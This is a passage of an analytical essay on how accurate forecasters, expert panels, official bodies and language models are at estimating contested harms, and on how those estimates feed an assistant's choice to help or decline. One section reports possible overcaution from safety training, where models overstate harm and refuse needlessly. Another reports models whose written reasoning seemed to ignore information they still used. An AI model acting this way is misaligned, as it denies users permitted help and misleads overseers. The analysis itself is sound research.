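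The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with superforecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, about half from each group, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

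Both groups also greatly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that language models far exceeded expectations on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a second-hand summary, reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, and experts 24.6%. These averages imply mean Brier scores on those outcomes of at least 0.81 for superforecasters and 0.56 for experts, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

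These figures cover only advances that happened, which favours whoever gave the higher probabilities, so they don't prove that the experts were better judges of AI in general. But they show how little averaging helps when nearly everyone errs in the same direction. They also weaken the finding of parity, because if several of the 38 questions depended on how fast AI would progress, the set provides less evidence than 38 unrelated questions would, just as Calleo's dependent seeds count for less than their number suggests.

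### The thin record of official bodies

Most official bodies don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. A researcher could instead count how many agents IARC later moved to a higher or lower group, but that would rely on IARC to judge its own work.

National weather services are the main exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when US forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. These forecasters learned within a day whether they had been right and had thousands of chances to improve. An agency that classifies chemicals may wait decades for comparable feedback or never get it.

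Managers in one Canadian intelligence unit had analysts attach numerical probabilities to their judgements. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Both calibration and discrimination were very good. The main error was underconfidence, whereas Tetlock found overconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give 0.8 to events that happen 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of this error by moving the forecasts away from 0.5, as extremizing does.

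Tetlock set the questions for his experts, while the analysts forecast whatever their reports covered, including many fairly easy matters. The unit also employed people to forecast and reviewed their work, which most agencies that assess harms don't do. These results therefore don't show that officials forecast better than academics.

Climate projections are closer to contested harms. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations. Some of the others had the physics about right but assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. After the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

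This is a good record for the underlying science, but only part of it is official. The IPCC published four of the projections, and the others came from individual research groups. "Consistent" means only that the difference from the observations wasn't statistically significant, so a vague projection is more likely to count as consistent than a precise one. The projections gave amounts of warming, so the study can't show whether claims that the IPCC calls "likely" come true at least 66% of the time.

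Official economic forecasts have done worse. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). Forecasters usually underestimated how deep a recession would be until the year was nearly over. Official and private-sector forecasts were almost identical, so an assistant that switched from one to the other would have gained almost nothing. The two sets of forecasts probably weren't independent, since both groups read the same data and each other's reports.

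In public health, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested whether estimates with higher GRADE ratings were more likely to hold up as new studies appeared, and found that the ratings predicted this poorly. The researchers, not an agency, had applied the ratings to past evidence, so the result bears on the rating system more than on any official body. It is still a reason to check how often "high certainty" findings survive before converting that rating into a probability near 1.

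### How far the records can be compared

No published study appears to have tested models, expert panels and official bodies on the same questions. The available studies compare sources in pairs: AI systems with superforecasters, superforecasters with experts, and official economists with private ones. Combining these results would not show that all the sources are about equally good, because each study could have missed a small difference. If each of the three comparisons missed a Brier gap of 0.01 in the same direction, the first and last sources would differ by 0.03, which is more than the superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench.

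These comparisons also don't connect to one another. The superforecasters in FRI's tournament answered different questions from those on ForecastBench, and the economists were forecasting growth, so their results are weak evidence of how well specialists in cancer or adolescent psychology forecast. The test conditions also differed. FRI fills in a missing ForecastBench answer as 0.5, so an entrant can't safely skip hard questions, while an agency can wait to make a statement until the evidence is clear.

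Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. If only 5% of the claims in a set are true, giving each one a probability of 0.05 scores 0.0475 without any knowledge of the individual claims. A source that scores 0.10 on that set does worse than this constant forecast, but 0.10 would be impressive on the Polymarket questions, where the constant forecast scored 0.216. Comparing each source with a simple rule on its own questions is more informative. By that standard, Tetlock's experts did worse than trend lines and the plain Claude models narrowly beat the overall rate, though results against different rules aren't equivalent.

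A direct test would collect probabilities for the same claims from all three sources and wait for the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) proposes a method that avoids the wait by asking AI systems about past dates and letting them search only what was available then. This works less well for comparing models with people, because experts can't forget what happened and a model may have learned it in training. For that comparison, the probabilities would have to be recorded before the outcomes are known. A developer could choose 200 health questions that large trials should answer within two years, record the model's probabilities and survey the relevant specialists. It would also have to find agencies willing to give probabilities.

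## Whether those track records carry over to contested harms

Forecasting questions usually resolve within months, when someone looks up a price or reads the news. Claims about contested harms are usually claims about causes, so a good record of forecasting interest rates helps an assistant only if the same skill works on causal claims.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and causal estimates

A forecast might give the share of a country's teenagers who will be depressed next year. A conditional forecast gives the chance that a teenager will be depressed if she uses social apps heavily. A causal estimate gives how much heavy use changes that chance. Next year's health survey can settle both forecasts. The causal estimate compares what happened to a teenager with what would have happened if she had used the apps less, which nobody observes.

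Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Among the lonely teenagers, 30% are depressed, compared with 5% of the others, and the apps don't change either rate. Lonely teenagers like the apps more, so 60% of them are heavy users, compared with 25% of the others. That makes 320 heavy users, of whom 46 (14%) are depressed, and 680 light users, of whom 54 (8%) are. A forecaster who gives 14% for heavy users and 8% for light users has made accurate conditional forecasts, but an assistant would be wrong to treat any of the gap as harm from the apps, because it comes entirely from the difference in loneliness between the two groups.

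One possible remedy, described in Astral Codex Ten, is to build a causal estimate from many conditional forecasts. If the forecaster gives separate figures for lonely teenagers and other teenagers, the gap between heavy and light users disappears. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a model. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

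Someone still has to choose which variables to control for. If the forecaster leaves out loneliness, the false effect remains. If the apps cause depression by keeping teenagers awake, a forecaster who compares only equally tired teenagers will miss that effect. Specialists who disagree about a harm often disagree about these choices.

Models also seem to be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap in a test in about 2025, and the models did not seem to fully understand the concept. Newer models have probably improved, but experts at the institute still thought they were worse than top superforecasters on such questions. The experts also said that a model told to assume fast AI progress just raises all its AI forecasts, without working out what the assumption implies. An assistant would need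 to work out such implications to answer a question like "if this mechanism is real, what would two notifications a night do to a 13-year-old?"

The institute is testing causal estimates directly in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see the full range of outcomes, then change one thing and repeat the process. The average difference between the two sets of replays is the true effect of the change, so they can score a model's estimate against it. The test assumes that the gap in accuracy between a model's forecasts and its causal estimates is about the same in the game as in the real world. That is doubtful for contested harms, because a model can learn the rules that determine what happens in Freeciv, but people who dispute a harm disagree about what causes what.

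There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten cites only one study of 25-year forecasts, and its forecasters were human. So there is no comparable track record for a model's estimate of how many lymphomas a weedkiller will cause over a working life.

### Testing estimates that have no answer

Some probabilities can't be scored by waiting to see what happens. If someone estimates a 20% chance that a certain kind of hacker breaks into a certain kind of hospital, one break-in is compatible with almost any true probability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposed a way to test such estimates and applied it to panels of language models.

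Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi procedure with models in every role, including the facilitator's. Five copies of one model played different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Since they couldn't check the final estimates, Lorenz and Fritz looked for signs of unreliability. A reliable panel has to be accurate on similar questions with known answers. Its estimates also have to improve when it gets relevant evidence and get worse when it loses that evidence. They treated failing either test as disqualifying, and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

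The questions with known answers came from three benchmarks that report how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate, showed the panel the others and asked for the missing one. For these questions they used a single round and averaged the five answers.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points | Error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
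|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results, though the correlations for BountyBench slightly overstate the panels' skill. BountyBench has three types of task, some easier than others, so guessing the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

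The panels also passed the evidence test. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. A panel that falls back on the average of the visible agents will tend to get a negative correlation, because hiding a strong agent lowers that average. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, and describing the benchmark hardly helped.

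So the panels did well largely because they knew roughly how capable each agent was and could place it among the others. This is rarely possible for contested harms. For example, no one can give a panel the measured effects of twenty similar apps on depression and ask it to predict the effect of the twenty-first. On CyberGym, the largest miss was for a hidden agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and an unfamiliar harm is more like that case.

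The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panelist gave a plausible range as well as a best estimate, and the ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals, but an assistant that needs the probability of a large effect has to interpret them somehow.

Suppose a panel estimates that an app causes 12 extra cases of depression per 1,000 teenagers, with a range of 6 to 18, and only an effect above 20 would matter. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a bell curve. If ranges like this contain the true value 90% of the time, the probability of an effect above 20 is about 0.01. If they contain it 80% of the time, the probability is about 0.04, and at 39% it is about 0.25. With a break-even credence of 0.2, the assistant would help in the first two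 cases and decline in the third, even though the panel's estimate is the same in all three.

### Accuracy or imitation

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In one, experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from an AI model of a given skill. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the study's two human panels by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so how closely a model agrees with experts depends on which experts it is compared with.

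In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. The models also underestimated ransom payments, because most panelists multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay, even though the question was only about victims who pay. The mistake was clear from their written reasons, and clearer wording mostly fixed it.

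The ice-sheet study, published in 2019, is closest to a contested harm because it covered effects far in the future. For 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 mm of sea-level rise and both models gave about 65 mm. By 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

When models and experts do agree, both may have judged the evidence well, or the models may have learned what experts in the field tend to say. The cybersecurity studies came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised those answers. But their training data included a great deal of earlier writing by similar experts.

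A model that imitates experts perfectly is exactly as accurate as they are. If the experts collectively give a probability of 0.6 to a harm that isn't real, the model does too, and comparing its answer with theirs won't reveal the error. Such a model would still be useful as a cheap substitute where no survey of experts exists, but a developer shouldn't pool its answer with a real survey as if it were a second opinion.

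Each panel of models has a similar problem. In the ransomware study, first-round answers differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After the facilitator's feedback, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging an answer's uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

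To distinguish accuracy from imitation, researchers need questions that experts often get wrong and that later get a clear answer.

### Predicting experiments

Predictions of experimental results are closer to harm claims than predictions of elections or share prices are. A researcher changes one thing and measures the result, so predicting the result often means estimating a causal effect, and that estimate can be checked against the measurement.

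*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave experts and an AI system pairs of ideas in language-model research and asked which had worked better. On 45 pairs, a majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The system was right 64.4% of the time. Picking the best researcher on each topic after seeing the scores would have raised the human result to 60.0%.

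A system that only imitated these experts would have scored about 50%, so the result suggests that this system had some skill of its own. But the evidence is weak, because the system got 29 of 45 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so they might have done better with more time.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, without letting the models search the web. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly, and the models showed no such ability. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable.

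Knowing which claims are predictable may help an assistant more than a few extra points of accuracy. If specialists can also tell which harm claims are predictable, a developer could ask them to rate each claim's predictability as well as its probability. The developer could then rely on the panel's estimate for claims the panel considers predictable, and stay near the overall rate for similar claims otherwise. A model that can't distinguish the two cases might give 0.9 just as readily in both.

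In both of these tests, a model may have read about some of the results. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using machine-learning experiments that people and models proposed during the study. Models predict each experiment's score, and the study compares their error with that of two simple guesses. Repeating the best score so far gives an error of 0.561, and repeating the last score gives 0.608.

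It also estimates how much error is unavoidable. Researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds, and the variation between runs implied that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, more than a third of the error from the better simple guess. Studies of teenagers vary at least as much from one sample to the next, so a source can be right about a mechanism and still mispredict the result of a particular trial.

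Machine-learning scores and chemical reactions are very different outcomes from depression or cancer. A better test would use unpublished trials on health and behaviour, such as one that pays teenagers to stay off an app for a month. Even that trial would measure a short-term effect, while the dispute is often about years of use.

### Harms that were once disputed

A researcher could also list harms that people disputed decades ago and have since settled, find out what each source said at the time, and score it. This method uses real harms and allows for long delays.

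Smoking is the obvious example. According to *Environment and cancer*, many scientists in the 1950s dismissed the evidence against tobacco as "only statistical" because it wasn't supported by randomised trials in people or by animal experiments. A survey of those scientists would have given too low a probability that smoking was harmful. But one case can't establish a track record, and the result of a larger test depends heavily on which cases are included.

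In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings about hazards such as asbestos. Its editors asked industry for examples of authorities acting on warnings that proved false, and found none suitable. A source that called every suspected harm real would get a perfect score on these cases.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 sequel. They gathered 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and accepted only four. A case counted only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk wasn't real. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on about another third was still unsettled. The others included alarms that never led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner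 concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objected in a comment published by Cambridge Network that this definition excludes baseless scares unless regulators act on them. For example, Hansen and Tickner describe large studies that found no link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, but they class the case as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

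That is a reasonable rule for counting bad regulations, but not for testing probabilities. The vaccine claim was a false claim of harm, and the agencies that rejected it deserve credit for that in their track record. Leaving such cases out makes false claims look rarer than they are.

Two of the four accepted cases aren't disputes about causes at all. American officials expected a corn disease to return in 1971 and swine flu to return in 1976, and neither did. Nor does a false alarm prove that the officials' probability was bad. President Ford committed $135 million to swine-flu vaccine, and the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, it was worth the money at any probability above about 7%. (This ignores the vaccine's side effects, which included some deaths.)

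The figure of four in 88 also isn't an error rate for regulators. Most of the cases came from a handful of works alleging needless health scares, so the list contains the alarms those works attacked and omits mistakes that nobody wrote about. In a review of the 2001 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard gave the example of drugs that companies abandon after a worrying laboratory test. Nobody finds out whether those drugs would have hurt anyone. He concluded that we can't know how often regulators get things right.

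Choosing cases more carefully would help with part of this. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) faced a similar problem when they compared American and European regulation in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. The political scientist David Vogel had concluded from prominent cases that Europe became more cautious than the United States after 1990. Wiener and his colleagues examined a representative sample of 100 risks and found no large overall shift. They argue that studying only the best-known risks creates selection bias.

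A researcher could test probabilities on cases drawn at random from a list that predates the answers, such as every substance an agency planned to review in 1980. Some cases would have to be left out because they are still unsettled today. Those are probably the ones most like current contested harms, so the score would still somewhat overstate accuracy on such harms.

### Hindsight in the training data

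Official bodies suit this test best because they left dated findings, though few contain probabilities. Experts left papers and letters. A present-day model was trained on text that reports how each controversy ended, so its answer about smoking doesn't show what answer it would have given with only the evidence available in 1950.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models, using 477 forecasting questions, in cases where the answer might already have been in their training data. The models' written reasoning appeared to comply, but their accuracy still reflected the information they were told to ignore. A developer therefore can't detect the problem by reading the reasoning, and the paper advises against testing models on events from before their training cutoff.

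Restricting the model's searches solves only part of the problem. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old prediction-market questions with an archive of Reddit posts fixed at a past date, but an outcome that is missing from the training data of this year's models may be in the training data of next year's. *Hindcast* also found that searching helped only when the archive already discussed what eventually decided the question, and made forecasts worse when the archive contained only speculation. Searching may therefore also worsen forecasts about contested harms, where speculation is often much easier to find than good evidence.

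A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of chat models with fixed cutoff dates, and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what one could have predicted without hindsight. If a model trained on text up to 1950 gave smoking a high probability of causing lung cancer, the evidence at the time must have been fairly persuasive. A low probability would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be poor at reasoning.

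Poor reasoning is a serious concern with existing models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. It got 43.3% of a set of easy science questions right, while a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, got 77.4%. Part of the gap may come from the questions' modern vocabulary and topics. But developers can improve a modern model by adding more text, while the supply of surviving text from before 1913 is limited.

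Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and the usual ways of teaching a model to answer questions rely on modern people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore took the answers in their training examples from old documents. They tested the cutoff by measuring how much probability the model assigned to descriptions of various events, and it assigned less to those of events after 1913. An earlier project's model had a 1930 cutoff but could still name the US president in 1936.

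A researcher with a good enough model of this kind could give it the studies available in 1950, ask for the probability that smoking causes cancer, and repeat this for a fair sample of old disputes. The model's scores would show whether language models can in principle judge contested harms from incomplete evidence. They would be weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude, which are far more capable and have learned from different text.

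Current models can take a different kind of historical test. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians state in advance what they expect missing evidence to show if it becomes public. A developer could ask a model, a panel of specialists and an agency to predict what a social-media company's sealed internal studies found, then score the predictions if a court releases the documents. Only specialists who had worked for the company could have already seen the answer. But the documents would show only what the company found, and its studies might have mistaken lonely teenagers' depression for an effect of the app.

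## Systematic bias in each source

When nobody can score a source's answers, a developer can still examine how the source produces them and whether its errors are probably too high or too low. Systematic bias can arise without anyone wanting a particular answer, so it is a different problem from deliberate influence.

A simple measure of bias is the average stated probability minus the share of claims that prove true. If a source gives 100 claims of harm an average probability of 0.30 and 20 of them prove true, its bias is +0.10. Suppose the evidence supports 0.20 for every claim and the break-even credence is 0.25, so the assistant should help. It will do so most of the time if its source makes small random errors, but it will decline every time if the source always adds 0.10.

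### Languages and viewpoints in the training text

Language models learn from what people choose to publish, mostly online. English makes up more than two-fifths of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, and text from before the web is scarce. A suspected harm gets a lot of coverage when a worrying study appears and much less when a later study finds no harm. A model influenced by how often people repeat a claim, as well as by the evidence for it, would overestimate the harm. For commercial products, company websites and advertising have the opposite effect. The net effect on probabilities of harm is unknown.

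The effect of language is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask the same question in two languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. Changing the language of the prompt moved the models' positions more than any other change tested, which suggests that some of the slant comes from the training text. A farmer who asks about glyphosate in French may therefore get a different probability of harm from one who asks in English.

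Studies of political slant usually give models a questionnaire and find that they lean left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, checked whether this lean carries over to concrete decisions. He gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. He also had the models vote on real Swiss referendums, where they sided most with two parties he classes as centrist and less with the left-wing parties. Consistency across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

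A left-wing score on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles a concrete decision. It is even weaker evidence that the model gets facts about risk wrong, because two people can agree on how dangerous a pesticide is but disagree about whether to ban it.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) is more relevant because it included politicised factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. It classed "yes" to that question as liberal and "no" as conservative. The two models it tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave liberal answers more often to Hispanic, female and non-binary users than to White or male ones, but gave conservative answers more often to Black users than to White ones.

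A liberal answer on this scale can also be correct. The evidence that climate change has made heatwaves more frequent is very strong, so a model that answers correctly could look slanted. But the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so a model that changes its answer with the user must be wrong for some of them. A developer can avoid this error by getting the probability once for each disputed mechanism, with no user's message in the prompt.

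A political slant can raise or lower estimates of harm, depending on the topic. If a left-leaning slant does affect a model's factual beliefs, the model would probably give an American user too high a probability for harms from pesticides and too low a probability for harms from legal cannabis.

### What preference training does to confidence

After a model has learned from raw text, developers typically train it on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of hedges. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models also give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the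 answers are right.

Benchmarks also encourage models to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so training for high scores teaches it to guess.

Overconfidence moves probabilities away from 0.5, so it raises some estimates of harm and lowers others. Suppose a model squares the odds that the evidence supports. It would then estimate 0.84 for a harm whose probability should be 0.70, and 0.06 for one that should be 0.20. If helping brings a benefit of 10 and the possible harm is 100, the break-even credence is 0.1, and the assistant would help in the second case when it should decline. An overconfident model is too permissive about speculative harms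 whose probability should be well below 0.5, and there are many of these. The average bias may not reveal this problem, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

Newer training methods may repair part of the damage. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, were better calibrated than comparable models that had only had instruction tuning, though the recovery was partial on factual questions. However, a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), concluded that training on rewards induces overconfidence, while training on example answers tends to keep models calibrated. The details of the reward may explain the difference, so a developer can't infer a model's calibration from the name of the training method.

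*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so on this task a stated 90% mainly indicated which model had produced it. Guessing an author's age is very different from judging a toxic effect, and the Metaculus forecasting results show that models can do much better. But replacing one model with another could still change how often the assistant declines, even if both are equally good at telling real harms from imaginary ones.

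Having a model review its own estimate may not help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an experiment in which models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting the estimate to the model as someone else's could reduce this effect.

### Caution from safety training

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and warn users about risks. People who rate answers for safety will usually penalize a missed danger more than an unnecessary warning. A model could learn from this to choose safer actions without changing its beliefs, or it could learn to overstate the probability of harm. In the second case, the assistant would count severity twice, as it does when it reads a precautionary listing as a probability.

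This inflation is plausible, but the available studies don't measure it. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models on safety data and found that they gave fewer harmful answers but reasoned less accurately on three benchmarks. Worse reasoning could produce errors in either direction. Barmettler found two models that voted No on 83–94% of referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, and he attributes this to an aversion to change. This pattern would fit caution learned in training, but Swiss voters also reject most citizens' initiatives, so the models may have learned that No is the usual result.

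A developer could test whether a model inflates its probabilities of harm by collecting resolved questions about suspected harms, such as whether a drug trial found more falls among older patients, and matching questions about suspected benefits, such as whether the trial found fewer. If the model's bias is +0.10 on the harms and close to zero on the benefits, caution is a likely cause. The developer could also ask for the same probability twice, once as a plain forecasting question and once after a user has asked for help with something that depends on it. A higher second estimate would suggest that the model's reluctance to help had raised it.

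### Two wordings of nearly the same question

In surveys of experts, the questionnaire itself introduces bias. The best-documented example is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation.

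Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or almost able, to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. Yet the gap between them has appeared in every round since the first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results.

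| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers separately, and then named a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what would be feasible.

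Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap. It doesn't know which format is more accurate, and it weights them equally in its published dates.

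Suppose an assistant is weighing a harm that can happen only if such machines are feasible by 2047. The 2023 question about tasks gives a probability of 50%. The question about occupations gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so a straight line between those points gives about 15% for 2047. If the break-even credence is 30%, the assistant would decline to help if it relied on the tasks question and would help if it relied on the occupations question.

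The framing could push the estimate in either direction, but the press has favoured the version that makes the harm look closer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations.

Small changes in wording don't always change survey answers much. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. But all three versions asked for a percentage without giving the odds of other events for comparison. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Experts are more used to numbers, so the effect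 on them may be smaller.

A survey result can also be misreported as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported this as a plain probability and corrected it after a critic objected. An expected share can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert is sure that 23 of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid", each of them gives almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

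### Who answers, and who pays

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, and 10% took part in the latest one. Those who declined could hold quite different views. In 2023, respondents gave extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 16.2% on the most general wording of the question. If non-respondents would have averaged 10%, the average for everyone contacted would have been about 11%.

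To limit this, AI Impacts offered people $50, left risk out of the invitation and compared respondents with non-respondents where it could. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so having fewer of them lowered the result. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried specialists didn't produce the median, though it doesn't rule out a difference between respondents and non-respondents within each group.

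The choice of whom to invite creates another bias. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' latest survey, because it takes names from conferences where those companies now publish less. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the field's 100 most cited authors. The researchers most eager to answer were those working on general intelligence, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that such people may be predisposed to expect it soon.

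Specialists in a harm have a similar reason to give it a high probability, since few people make a career of studying a danger they don't believe in. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 specialists in AI risk judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. The specialists' concern may have led them to the field, or their knowledge may have made them concerned, and the survey can't show which. A developer could also consult people with the same technical training who work on something else, such as toxicologists who have never studied the chemical in dispute. They would know less about the evidence but have less reason to have chosen a side.

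Funding can bias research toward finding harm or toward finding none. A company that sells a product usually wants studies that find no harm, as the makers of glyphosate did. A researcher whose grants come from people worried about a harm has an incentive to find it. Funding can bias research even when nobody is dishonest, because a funder can choose researchers who already agree with it.

AI Impacts doubts that its funders affected its survey. It says it had little trouble finding money and paid much of it to respondents to reduce bias. This is the organiser's own defence, but outsiders can check the published questions and methods for slanted wording. It is harder for them to see how funding shaped what the respondents had read and worked on.

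### Official bodies and the airborne virus

Officials get more blame for some mistakes than for others. If a drug regulator approves a drug that injures people, the victims can name the drug and the agency, but if it delays a good drug, the people who would have benefited seldom find out. This gives the regulator a reason to overestimate harm, beyond any precautionary threshold it has openly adopted. Officials who issue public warnings may be more embarrassed by a false alarm than by a missed danger, which would give them a reason to underestimate harm.

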